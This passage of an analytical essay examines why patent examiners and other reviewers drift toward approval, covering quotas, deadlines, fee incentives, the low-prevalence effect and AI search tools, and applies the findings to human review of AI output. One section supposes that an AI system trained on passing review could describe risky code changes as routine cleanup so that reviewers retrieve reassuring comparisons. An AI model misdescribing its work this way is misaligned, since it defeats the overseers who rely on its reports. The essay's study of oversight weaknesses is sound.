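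The year an examiner was hired is a more plausible explanation. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Patent Office Cohorts*, estimate that examiners hired in 1993 have a grant rate about 11 percentage points higher than those hired in the late 2000s, after allowing for experience and the year of the decision. They attribute this to habits that examiners form during training. When the office began a quality campaign in 2003 and 2004, grant rates fell somewhat among all examiners, but those hired afterwards still granted less often than those hired earlier. Nearly all of Lemley and Sampat's examiners had joined by 2002, so this gap can't explain their result, but earlier intakes may have differed in the same way.

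All these estimates share a mathematical problem, because an examiner's years of service always equal the current year minus the year of hiring. If every examiner became one point more generous each year, a model with a baseline for each examiner and each calendar year could fit the decisions equally well with the whole office becoming more generous and experience having no effect. Frakes and Wasserman address this problem by treating the grant rate as constant within two-year blocks of experience, and they report a similar curve with three-year and four-year blocks. The curve's overall tilt depends on that assumption but its bend doesn't, so we can be fairly confident that examiners' early rise in generosity doesn't continue at the same pace, and less confident that they end up exactly where they began. The decline within GS-14 should be less affected, since examiners reach that grade after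 different lengths of service.

In *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 14 patent examiners with different traits, each deciding the same 100 appealed cases. A high seniority score made the model 6.4 points more likely to grant a patent or invite an amendment, though the instructions did not say whether seniority should make it more or less lenient. The simulated examiners had no careers or shrinking time budgets, so the model probably learned the association from text about senior professionals. An organisation that tells an AI reviewer to act as a senior expert may therefore make it more lenient without intending to.

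### Does the threshold itself move?

Reviewers' thresholds can change. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Learning in the Workplace*, found that when the grant rate of an examiner's colleagues rises by one standard deviation, an examiner in the first two years at the office raises their own by 0.15 standard deviations. New examiners may be copying their colleagues' strictness, or they may be learning from them where to look for prior art, which would change their sensitivity rather than their threshold. Either way, their grant rates follow their colleagues', so they can become stricter as easily as more lenient.

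Exam marking offers a cleaner test, because an exam board can give many markers the same essay. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, studied the markers of a national English writing test for 14-year-olds in England. They found no significant trend towards leniency or severity over the few weeks of marking, although individual markers' severity was unstable. Less experienced markers appeared harsher, as new patent examiners do, but that difference was not significant either.

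The best-known claim of drift within a single day comes from parole hearings. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after a food break. It looked as though tired or hungry judges fell back on the easy answer, which in parole cases is to refuse. Fatigue would instead push patent examiners towards granting, because that is their easy answer.

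Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of the cases was not random. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole at any hour, usually went last. Glöckner (2016) added that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch would produce some of the decline without any change in their standards. Fatigue may still play a part, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the original figures suggest.

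The same mistake would be easy to make with AI output. If review software puts the simplest code changes first, approvals will fall during the day even if the reviewers' standards never change. If an AI agent does its routine steps first and its risky ones last, reviewers will appear to become stricter. Putting cases in random order, where the work allows it, removes the problem.

### When faults are rare

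The evidence that reviewers change when faults become rarer is much stronger. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and study it mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target and say whether it is present, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. A missed target corresponds to a false acceptance.

Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in a laboratory experiment in 2005, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarises their results. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert mammogram readers on the same cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and in a test where it was common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game.

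| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search | 7% (target in 50% of images) | 30% (target in 1% of images) |
| Mammograms | 12% (high-prevalence test) | 30% (clinic) |
| Baggage game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

The game figures in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* come from different items, and the rare ones may also have been harder to see. Still, the figures suggest that how often each *kind* of fault occurs matters, as well as how often faults occur overall. A reviewer who often finds small errors may still miss a type that turns up once in a thousand cases.

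In signal detection terms, reviewers mostly change their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.1), about as much in professionals as in novices. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. A leading model of the effect, which the paper describes, also includes a quitting threshold, meaning how long a person searches before deciding that nothing is there.

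The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest effects, which often happens when researchers leave weak results unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Some studies don't find the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more lesions of the rarer types, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention rather than a deliberate change of standard.

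The shift toward leniency was considerably bigger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing. Without feedback, the shift reverses in some tasks where people sort items one at a time, and they start to include borderline examples of a category as clear ones become rare.

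Most reviewers outside the laboratory get feedback late, if at all, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect on them. But the feedback they do get can be one-sided. Patent examiners, for example, rarely hear about patents they wrongly granted. In the experiments, false feedback that overstated how often people missed targets made them more willing to report one. Hearing only about needless rejections could plausibly have the opposite effect, though that is an extrapolation.

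The rarity of problems is unlikely to explain the examiners' record, since they reject at least one claim in most applications. In breast screening, however, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. The situation of people reviewing a reliable AI system may be closer to that of breast screeners, because they would rarely see an error.

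### What happens as AI output improves

If the low-prevalence effect carries over to AI output, reviewers will miss a larger share of the faults as the system gets better. This is an inference, because the experiments used letters, X-rays and luggage, and reading an argument or a code change is different from scanning an image. The tasks are similar in that a mammogram, like a document, stays in front of the reader until the reader chooses to move on.

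Fewer faults can get through even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs and misses faults at the rates found in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. If half the outputs are faulty and the reviewer misses 7 percent of the faults, 35 get through. If the system improves until only 1 percent are faulty and the reviewer misses 30 percent, 3 get through. The organisation is much better off, but if it assumes that reviewers still catch 93 percent of faults, it will expect 0.7 to get through, and the actual number will be about four times as high. This error matters most when the few remaining faults are severe, and when the argument for deploying the system relies on human review to catch them.

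Reviewers who demand more evidence when faults are rare are not necessarily being careless. Let p be the share of work that is faulty. To keep the total harm from both kinds of error as low as possible, a reviewer should reject an item only when the evidence is more likely to come from faulty work than from sound work by a factor greater than

((1 − p) / p) × (harm of a false rejection / harm of a false acceptance).

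If the two errors do equal harm, the required factor is 1 when half the work is faulty and 99 when 1% is. Reviewers are then right to become more lenient as the work improves. Leniency becomes dangerous when accepting faulty work does far more harm than rejecting sound work, because a reviewer's sense of what is normal adjusts to how often faults occur, not to how much damage they do.

### Telling the causes apart

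Approval rates alone can't separate these causes, because each one raises the rate. To tell them apart, an organisation would need a record of who reviewed each item, when, and how much time they had, plus a set of items with known faults.

| Cause of rising approvals | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Shrinking time budgets | Approvals jump when the hours per case change, and reviewers whose hours stay the same show no jump |
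| Strict reviewers leaving | The rise disappears when each reviewer is compared only with their own earlier decisions |
| A shift of threshold | The same reviewer, with the same hours and the same mix of work, rejects fewer known faulty items and fewer known sound ones than before |
| Rarer faults | The reviewer's treatment of identical items changes when the share of faulty work around them changes, and changes back when that share is restored |

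The causes can also work together, since the rarity of faults acts largely by moving the reviewer's threshold. Faulty items planted to test reviewers need to be scarce, because they make faults more common and so could make reviewers more alert than usual. If one output in a thousand is normally faulty, an organisation can't learn how its reviewers usually perform by planting a fault in every twentieth. This possible increase in alertness is why *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) investigates added test items as a remedy.

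## How do quotas, deadlines and pay affect what examiners approve?

An examiner's hours per application are an average, so they can spend most of a week on one application and rush the next few. How examiners divide their time depends on what the office counts as finished work and when it counts that work.

### How examiners earn credit

US examiners must meet a quota of work credits, known as counts, every two weeks and every quarter. The quota, like the time budget, depends on the examiner's field and pay grade. According to Frakes and Wasserman's *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2016), examiners who miss the quota can lose their jobs, and those who want a promotion usually have to exceed it.

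Traditionally, an examiner earned credit on an application when they sent the first decision and again when the case closed. A case closes when the examiner allows the application, or when the applicant gives up or pays to reopen the examination. In 2010 the office began giving partial credit for final rejections and for interviews that the examiner initiates, but an examiner can still earn at most two credits per application.

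| Examiner's action | Credit | What the examiner must write |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, rejecting claims | Yes | Grounds for the rejection |
| Second rejection that is not final | None | New grounds |
| Final rejection | Partial since 2010, with the rest when the case closes | Grounds, and an answer to the applicant's arguments |
| Allowance | Yes, because it closes the case | No reasons required |

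Under these rules, an examiner who allows an application at the first decision earns both credits in a single round. One who keeps rejecting it also gets the closing credit eventually, but may have to argue with the applicant's attorney for months first. Frakes and Wasserman (2024) write in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* that examiners are also instructed to allow an application if they cannot find a basis for rejecting it within a set number of hours.

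Examiners get no credit for a second non-final rejection, which discourages them from correcting themselves. The rule has a reason, since examiners usually issue a second one after leaving a ground out of the first, and the office treats this as a sign of a poor first review. But an examiner who finds a decisive document late in the case must then write it up without credit, when allowing the application would close the case. An organisation that pays people for each AI output they clear would create the same problem if it gave them no credit for reopening an earlier decision.

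### The last day of the quota period

Frakes and Wasserman collected the dates of examiners' decisions on nearly two million applications filed between 2001 and 2012. A two-week quota period has ten working days, so examiners who worked steadily would send about 10 percent of their first decisions on the last day. The examiners in the data sent nearly half. The share fell to 35 percent in the second round of decisions and to 11 percent, close to the steady rate, in the third. We would expect this pattern if examiners were putting off unpleasant work, because most of the effort of understanding a new invention comes in the first round.

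Examiners in a hurry could grant applications without a proper search, or they could issue what patent attorneys call a shotgun rejection, a hasty and poorly supported one. For example, an examiner might reject an invention as not new by citing an article that plainly doesn't describe it. The applicant will point this out, but by then the examiner will have met the quota and can review the application properly in the next round. An examiner who grants an application hastily gets no second chance to review it, and a bad grant could count against them in a performance review.

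Examiners mostly chose the rejection. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner only with themselves, as in the promotion studies, and found that examiners were much less likely to allow an application on the last day. Their later paper put the gap at 60 to 100 percent of the average rate at which examiners allow applications at the first decision, which is 11 percent. These figures imply that examiners allowed roughly 15 percent of applications on ordinary days and 7 percent on the last day.

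Most of these rejections did not last. Applicants whose first decision came on the last day ended up with patents almost as often as other applicants, but their examiners were more likely to issue a second non-final rejection. The measured harm is therefore mainly delay. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that such delays account for up to 17 percent of the growth in the office's backlog over the period.

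This seems to contradict the finding that examiners grant more patents when promotion cuts their hours. I think the difference is whether an examiner can make up the time later. An examiner who is short of time on the last Monday of a quota period can reject an application now and read it carefully next month. A promoted examiner will be short of time next month too, so a quick rejection adds to a backlog that will never shrink, and eventually the only way to close the case without much more work is to grant it. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but their results are compatible because one covers first decisions and the other covers final outcomes.

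If the explanation is right, the effect of deadlines on people who review AI output will depend on how much time they gain by sending work back. A patent applicant usually takes two or three months to reply to a rejection. An AI coding agent may return a revised version within minutes, so a reviewer gains almost no time by rejecting its work. Approval would then be the only quick way to clear the queue, even with a deadline only once a fortnight. This is an inference from how the two kinds of work are organised, and the examiner data can't confirm it.

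It is also uncertain whether procrastination causes the bunching. Examiners may deliberately leave the hardest applications until last, so last-day applications would receive more rejections even if nobody rushed. However, Frakes and Wasserman show that examiners made last-day decisions more often as soon as they started working from home, where supervisors can't see them. The office introduced home working to different examiners at different times, so some other change in a particular year is unlikely to explain the increase. There is no clear reason why home working would make examiners sort their cases differently, but the researchers have since accepted that sorting may explain part of the pattern.

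### Rewarding speed every day

Examiners had lost nothing by waiting until the last day of the period, so in 2011 the office tried to stop the bunching by rewarding speed throughout the period. It based 20 percent of each examiner's performance score on their average processing time in days. Examiners who hit the new targets could earn a small quarterly bonus of 0.25 to 0.75 percent of salary, with a further 0.5 to 1 percent for hitting them consistently over four quarters.

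Frakes and Wasserman report that, with these small bonuses, the share of first decisions made on the last day of the fortnight quickly fell by about half. An application's chance of being allowed at the first decision also no longer depended on which day the examiner finished it.

Pressure to be quick every day could still have made all the reviews slightly worse. To check this, the study compares examiners whom the new scheme affected more with those it affected less. GS-14 examiners need no one else's signature, so they control the date on which they get credit. Junior examiners don't control that date, so they have less incentive to finish a day or two earlier. If the scheme damaged quality, GS-14 examiners' decisions should have become worse relative to junior examiners' decisions.

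The average length of GS-14 examiners' examinations fell, but neither their false acceptances nor their false rejections rose relative to the comparison group, judged by the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions.

However, this comparison can only detect differences between the two groups. Junior examiners were also eligible for the bonuses, so if the scheme had made everyone equally careless, the study would have found no effect on quality. The study also covers only inventions with a European application. The results are good evidence that the office could spread the work more evenly without an obvious loss of accuracy, but not that more speed is always harmless. The scheme rewarded examiners for finishing the same number of cases earlier, which is a different kind of pressure from a quota that requires more cases.

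### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful comparison because its deadlines apply to individual decisions and its mistakes can be easier to see. Since 1992 it has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, agreed to decide on most new drugs within a fixed number of months. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before the FDA's deadline with drugs approved at other times. Companies more often withdrew the pre-deadline drugs for safety reasons, and those drugs were more likely to receive a serious safety warning later.

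FDA staff disputed the data, and the journal published a correction the same year, so it is best not to quote the original article's odds ratios. Safety withdrawals are also rare, so any estimate of them is imprecise. In a fuller analysis in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before the deadlines and that these approvals had higher rates of later safety problems. As a possible mechanism, they suggested that a deadline cuts short the final stage of discussion within the agency.

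Case difficulty is a serious alternative explanation here too. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to assess, so it is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches, and it may also be more likely to cause harm after approval. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be riskier even if the deadline didn't make the decisions any worse. The study also includes only drugs that the FDA approved, so it can't show how many good drugs the agency turned down or delayed under the same pressure.

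A patent examiner's hasty first rejection can be corrected within the same case, and mostly is, whereas a drug approval takes effect immediately and the evidence of a mistake comes from patients. Deadlines for reviewing AI output are therefore riskiest where a later review can't undo the decision.

### Fees that depend on granting

The patent office as a whole also has a financial reason to grant patents. Fees fund the office, but its examination fees don't cover the cost of examination. In 2016 it spent about $4,200 on the average application, but charged large companies $1,600 for examination, small firms half that, and the smallest applicants a quarter. It makes up the difference with an issue fee, charged when it grants a patent, and renewal fees of $1,600, $3,600 and $7,400 over the patent's life. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid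 Patents*, report that examination fees brought in about $880 million that year, and issue and renewal fees nearly $1.5 billion. Wasserman (2019), in *Testimony of Melissa F. Wasserman*, told a Senate subcommittee that she knew of no other federal agency whose budget depends so heavily on the decisions it makes in its main task. She noted that the FDA gets no extra fee for approving a drug.

To test whether the patent office acts on this incentive, the two researchers examined what happened when fee income fell short of costs, using 4.7 million applications over about 20 years. Because better applications would also raise the grant rate, they compared groups that bring in different amounts of money. Large companies pay higher fees than small ones, and owners renew patents much more often in some technologies than in others. During shortfalls, grant rates rose for the more profitable groups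 relative to the less profitable ones. The quality of applications is unlikely to have changed in the same way.

The design measures a difference between groups, so it doesn't show how many extra patents the office granted altogether. It is also unclear how the office's finances would influence individual examiners, who receive none of the fees. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that senior officials may give instructions to particular technology groups, or that examiners may respond to the office's financial problems unprompted. In related work on shortfalls, they found that senior examiners raised their grant rates more than junior ones, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

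The office can also save money by granting patents. A rejected applicant can always apply again, and the fee for a repeat application doesn't cover the cost of examining it. The office can avoid repeats by allowing the first application. About 40 percent of applications in 2016 were repeats, up from 11 percent in 1980. When the backlog began to grow quickly in the mid-1990s, the office's grant rate rose more in technologies where applicants tend to refile than in those where they don't.

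Because of these incentives, Frakes and Wasserman propose changing the fees and limiting repeat applications, as well as giving examiners more time. The examination fee would rise to cover the full cost of examination. Owners would still pay to renew patents, but that money would no longer fund the office. Some of it could subsidise small applicants, who would lose their fixed discount.

One objection to higher fees is that they would deter some inventors with good ideas. The researchers reply that attorneys' bills are a much larger part of the cost of a patent than fees are, and that small fee increases have had almost no effect on the number of applications. But covering the 2016 cost would have required a large company's fee to rise more than two and a half times, and evidence from small increases may be a poor guide to the effect of such a large one.

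The incentive may also be weaker now than in the years they studied, because they found that the office acted on it only when money was short. In Kappos (2026), *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, a former director of the office says it froze hiring, suspended training and cut overtime when fee income fell in 2009. In 2011, Congress let the office set its own fees. Kappos says it has since used that power seven times and built a reserve it previously lacked, and he wants Congress to renew the power for a long term. A reserve should protect examiners from sudden shortfalls, but most of the office's income would still depend on granting patents.

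Companies that sell AI systems may face a similar conflict when their own staff decide whether a system's work is good enough to deliver or whether a new system is safe enough to release. The patent results suggest that the conflict would affect these decisions most when money is tight, even if no reviewer is paid for approvals.

### More applications per examiner in 2025 and 2026

The number of patent applications waiting for a first decision rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025. The average wait for that decision grew from 14.8 to 20.5 months, according to AGA (2026), which cites the patent office's report for fiscal 2025. In September 2025 the office set a goal of cutting the backlog to below 599,000.

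The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this effort in November 2026. According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, the patent office now requires examiners to review more applications, gives them less training and has expanded their use of AI search tools. By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000 applications, but applicants' average wait for a final decision was 11 percent longer than in January 2025.

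Several things could explain why final decisions are taking longer while the backlog shrinks. The backlog counts only applications that have had no decision, so an examiner can reduce it by issuing a hasty first rejection and leaving most of the work for later. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that applicants' requests to continue a rejected case have risen sharply, and attributes this partly to the office's success in cutting the backlog. More first decisions may be poor, but making more first decisions would lead to more requests even if the decisions were good. The office has also been concentrating on its oldest applications, which raises the average wait when they are finally decided. The 11 percent figure is therefore not evidence of worse examination, although it is what we would see if examiners were issuing more hasty rejections.

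Attrition among examiners also rose, from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025, and it was still 7.6 percent over the 12 months to August 2026. At its average rate of decline since January 2025, the backlog would reach the goal in about three years. But GAO expects reaching the goal to take until at least 2031 unless fewer examiners leave, even with the remaining examiners doing more work.

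The figures for the backlog, waiting times and attrition are measurements, and the 2031 date is a projection from them. The warnings about quality come from interviews in which examiners, their union and former officials told GAO that heavier quotas and less training could make examinations worse and keep attrition high. They know the work well, but the union also has an interest in lighter quotas. The promotion studies support their concern, since a higher quota means less time per application unless examiners work longer hours or the new tools save them time. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because promoted examiners get fewer hours per application after years of practice, while the new quotas apply alongside cuts in training.

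Attrition could make any fall in quality harder to see. New examiners grant fewer patents than experienced ones, so if the office replaces examiners who leave with new hires, its grant rate could stay level or fall while examiners at every level of experience become more lenient.

The office had defended its approach before GAO's report came out. In April 2026 its director, John Squires, said the trends were moving in the right direction, the office was about halfway to its hiring target, and it was steadily giving examiners new AI tools. IPO's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026) adds that, for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had issued more first decisions during the fiscal year than the office received applications. In IPO's *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts*, an official named Wallace said the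 office was returning experienced examiners to core examination work and training new ones on live cases earlier to maintain quality. These statements give reasons to think quality might hold up, but like the union's warnings, they don't measure it.

The effect of the quotas on the grant rate will be difficult to measure because the office changed the workload, the training and the search tools in the same period. A staggered start, like that of home working, would make the effect easier to measure. The office could raise quotas in some art units several months before others and compare their decisions with those of the European office in the meantime.

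In October 2026, Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Whether that would also improve decisions depends partly on the quota. If an agent saves an examiner five hours per application and the office raises the quota to match, the examiner has no more time than before to think about what the agent found.

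## Do better search tools help examiners find the decisive evidence?

Examiners spend about 40 percent of their time searching for prior art, according to GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), an audit that drew on six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In most of the groups, examiners said they often don't complete a thorough search because they lack the time. If an average application takes 19 hours, searching takes seven or eight. A tool that found the right documents in minutes could make up for much of the time examiners lose to promotions and quotas. Whether it would also improve decisions depends on which documents it finds, because a single earlier patent can settle a case.

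### An experiment with one decisive patent

In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) asked 221 business students to examine a patent application. Some students searched for prior art by keyword, and the others used a machine-learning tool that looks for earlier patents similar to the application. A random half of the students also received advice from an expert. One earlier patent was decisive, but it described its invention in different words from the application.

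The machine-learning tool returned documents closer in wording to the application, and the students who used it did worse at finding the decisive patent. Expert advice helped with both tools. Choudhury and colleagues call the underlying problem "input incompleteness". The tool can only work from the text it receives, and whoever wrote it may have a reason to leave out the most useful words.

The sample is fairly small for these comparisons. If each tool had about 110 users, the difference between the shares who found the patent would have a standard error of up to 6.7 percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 19 points or more. Testing whether advice helps users of the machine-learning tool more than it helps keyword searchers is even harder, because it involves four groups of about 55 students and the standard error could reach 13 points. The experiment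 is therefore better evidence that expertise still helps people who use a machine-learning tool than that the tool makes expertise more valuable.

The value of the advice also depends on how specific it was. A hint about the words used in the decisive patent would help almost anyone find it, whereas general knowledge of the field might help less.

Professional examiners differ from the students in ways that could affect the results. They have technical training and years of practice in rewording failed searches, so a misleading list of results might do them less harm. They also have quotas, which could make them more likely to stop at the first plausible list. The experiment depended on a patent with unusual wording, so it shows that a similarity search can fail in such a case but not how often such cases occur. The tool dates from the 2010s, and search technology has improved a great deal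 since.

### How an applicant's wording can mislead the search

The simplest kind of similarity search compares the words in two documents. One common score, for documents reduced to lists of distinct words, is

similarity = shared words / √(words in the first × words in the second).

Suppose an application claims a "resilient annular closure for a beverage vessel". One earlier patent describes a "resilient annular closure for a paint vessel", and another describes a "rubber ring that seals a bottle". Apart from "for" and "a", the application and the paint patent have five words each and share four, which gives a score of 0.8. The bottle patent shares none of the application's five words, so it scores 0. The search ranks the paint patent first, even though the bottle patent may be the one that shows the invention is not new. An examiner who knows about bottles would think to search for "ring"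 and "seal".

Newer tools avoid this mistake. They use a neural network to convert each text into a long list of numbers, and developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Rubber ring" and "resilient annular closure" should then score as a close match. But a document's overall score can still be low if only a small part of it is relevant, such as one paragraph about the ring in a patent on bottling machinery.

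Some examiners believe applicants deliberately make their inventions hard to recognise. In an internal survey that GAO quotes, examiners described applicants who write first claims "so broad they obscure the purported invention" and amend them heavily after the first decision. Examiners also complained that applicants disclose so many earlier patents that nobody has time to read them all. Patent office officials said applicants may write broad claims because they don't yet know which version of the invention will sell, and may disclose too much because they fear being accused of hiding something.

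The examiner's search suffers whichever explanation is right. The first search covers claims that the applicant later rewrites, and examiners get much less time for the second round. One anonymous examiner in the focus groups said it was four hours, which was not enough to re-examine a completely rewritten set of claims.

AI output could skew a reviewer's search results in a similar way. If an AI system describes a risky code change as routine cleanup, a tool that retrieves similar past changes will probably return harmless ones. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training a system partly on whether its work passes review could favour descriptions that retrieve reassuring comparisons. This is an inference from the patent experiment, where a person chose the wording and the search tool was much simpler.

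### What US examiners have now

The patent office has offered examiners an AI tool called Similarity Search since 2022. According to the USPTO announcement, the examiner chooses which parts of the application to submit, and the tool lists similar US and foreign patent documents. The examiner can refine the search by highlighting text or choosing patent classification categories. Another tool, More Like This, recommends documents similar to one the examiner has already found, so it is of little use if that document is unlike the evidence the examiner needs.

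Highlighting passages lets examiners correct for misleading wording. An examiner who understands the invention can select the paragraph that describes its essential feature and leave out the rest. Filtering by category is riskier. GAO points out that when the office misclassifies an application, later examiners who search by category have trouble finding the resulting patent. A search by meaning could find it, but not if the examiner has filtered out the category it was put in.

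In October 2025 the office launched ASAP!, a pilot that sends applicants AI-generated search results before an examiner starts work, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026). Under the original terms, Mondaq reports, the pilot covered new applications filed between October 20, 2025 and April 20, 2026, and applicants had to ask to join and pay a fee.

An honest applicant can use the results to narrow the claims or abandon a hopeless application, which saves the examiner work. But the results also show applicants which documents the office's software associates with their wording, and some could learn to write around the software. Because participants volunteered, comparing their applications with everyone else's would be misleading. GAO also found that, for seven of the 14 earlier pilots it reviewed, the office had not evaluated outcomes to help decide whether to expand them.

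The office added more tools in 2026. In March, Robertson's *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (2026) reported that examiners would start receiving new search and pre-examination tools within weeks. Four senior officials held a webinar on the plans in April. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026) describes the office as moving deliberately towards generative AI, which can write text as well as retrieve it. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO* notes that the tools so far covered searching and the stage before examination. Examiners still had to judge whether an invention was obvious.

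Will (2026) reports in *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* that the office had more than 20 AI capabilities by September. Over 7,000 people were using its language model, Scout, daily or weekly. Another tool had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners, equivalent to about a fifth of the new applications the office receives in a year. Summaries save reading time, but if a summary leaves out a detail that could have identified the decisive patent, an examiner who takes search terms from the summary will miss that detail too.

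According to Will, the office is also considering tools that draft office actions. These could have a larger effect than better search. If software wrote the first draft of a rejection, rejecting an application would take the examiner little more effort than granting it, which would weaken the default to accept. But examiners could also use the tools to produce hasty rejections faster. The outcome would probably depend on whether examiners had time to check the drafts.

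AI agents would go further, since they can run a series of searches and decide what to read next. Graham reports that the acting commissioner, Schindler, said in October 2026 that agents could shorten the review process to one year because "you can pick up the phone and have ...". The office was then looking to adopt agents. His remark suggests that he expects part of the gain to come from examiners talking to applicants more, which no search benchmark would measure.

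### The office's claims and the examiners' complaints

The office's leaders are enthusiastic about AI tools. The director, Squires, told lawmakers that they would become "our examiners' superpowers" and said some produce search results in seconds instead of months, according to *AI to Power Major US Patent System Overhaul, Says USPTO Chief*. The months must refer to applicants' wait, since the examiner's own search takes hours. Deborah Stephens, the chief information officer, said in Will's report that "the examiner leads" and that the office would make sure its AI was sound before releasing it.

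GAO reports that in the office's own 2024 survey, 46 percent of examiners said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their prior art search tools. The office sends such surveys to a representative sample of more than 700 examiners, so this is much better evidence than a few complaints. Examiners surveyed in fiscal 2023 also said that the AI tools available then made examinations longer and were not yet useful. In the focus groups, one examiner said the search system broke down every time they used it, and another said it was hard to get back into a rhythm after an interruption.

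These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The complaints date from 2023 to early 2025, before most of the new tools arrived, and many concern crashes rather than the quality of the results. The office's claims are more recent, but its published figures count users and summaries. A tool can be popular because it saves time, whether or not it finds better documents. An AI search could also lengthen an examination, because examiners who don't trust it enough to drop their keyword search have to run both and read two lists.

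The student experiment also raises concern about how much examiners know about the inventions they examine. In a 2016 survey, GAO estimated that only 42 percent of examiners always or often received applications in areas where they already knew the prior art from their education or earlier work. In the 2025 audit, examiners in most focus groups said they had to teach themselves unfamiliar technologies. GAO found in November 2026 that the office had since expanded AI search while cutting training and requiring more reviews. If the students' results carry over to examiners, the training cuts remove some of the knowledge they need to notice when a search has gone wrong.

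### Finding a document, opening it and using it

The best recent evidence on what AI agents can do comes from *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents 1,000 US patent applications in their original form and asked them to search for prior art, decide the case and write the first office action. The agents could search about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers by keyword, by meaning, or with a formula that ranks documents by shared words. Search results showed only titles and abstracts, so an agent had to open a document to learn more.

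The table shows the percentage of the real examiner's cited documents that each agent found, opened and used as grounds in its own office action. The last column shows how often the agent reached the same decision as the examiner. PatEx-Agent is a version of the small model Qwen3.5-4B that the researchers trained on about 3,000 good searches.

| Agent | Found | Opened | Used as grounds | Same decision as examiner |
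|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7 | 35.6 | 32.4 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.1 | 26.8 | 24.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5 | 21.8 | 19.5 | 87.6 |
| PatEx-Agent | 38.7 | 23.2 | 18.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.2 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 69.7 |

Claude Opus 5 did best at all three stages, but about half of the documents the examiners cited never appeared in its search results. Another 13 percent appeared, but the agent didn't open them. It used nearly all of the cited documents it opened, so its main difficulties were searching and choosing what to read. Wang and colleagues describe one application where an agent's search returned the document the examiner had relied on. The agent neither opened nor cited it, and its office action missed part of the legal case.

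The pattern was different for scientific papers. PatEx-Agent found 69 percent of the papers that examiners had cited, perhaps because there were far fewer papers to search, but it opened only 38 percent and used 28 percent. An organisation that measured only whether its search tool returned the right paper would greatly overestimate how often the agent opened or used it.

The 87 percent agreement on decisions gives little reason to think that the agents judged the inventions well. On average, US examiners allow only about 11 percent of applications at the first decision. If the 1,000 applications are typical, an agent that rejected everything without searching would agree with the examiner about 89 percent of the time. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest agreement rate, but it used fewer than a fifth of the examiners' documents.

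The figures for documents, on the other hand, may understate the agents' performance. Several documents can often support the same rejection, and an agent gets no credit for finding a good one that the examiner didn't cite. Examiners also run out of time, so their lists are incomplete. To interpret the 32 percent, we would need to know how many of the same documents a second examiner would cite, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

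The search was also easier than a real one in some respects. The researchers made sure the collection included every document the examiners had cited, and it held about a million patents. The US patent office alone had issued more than 12 million by 2024. The researchers didn't test any OpenAI or Google agents, and newer models may do better.

### Have newer tools solved the wording problem?

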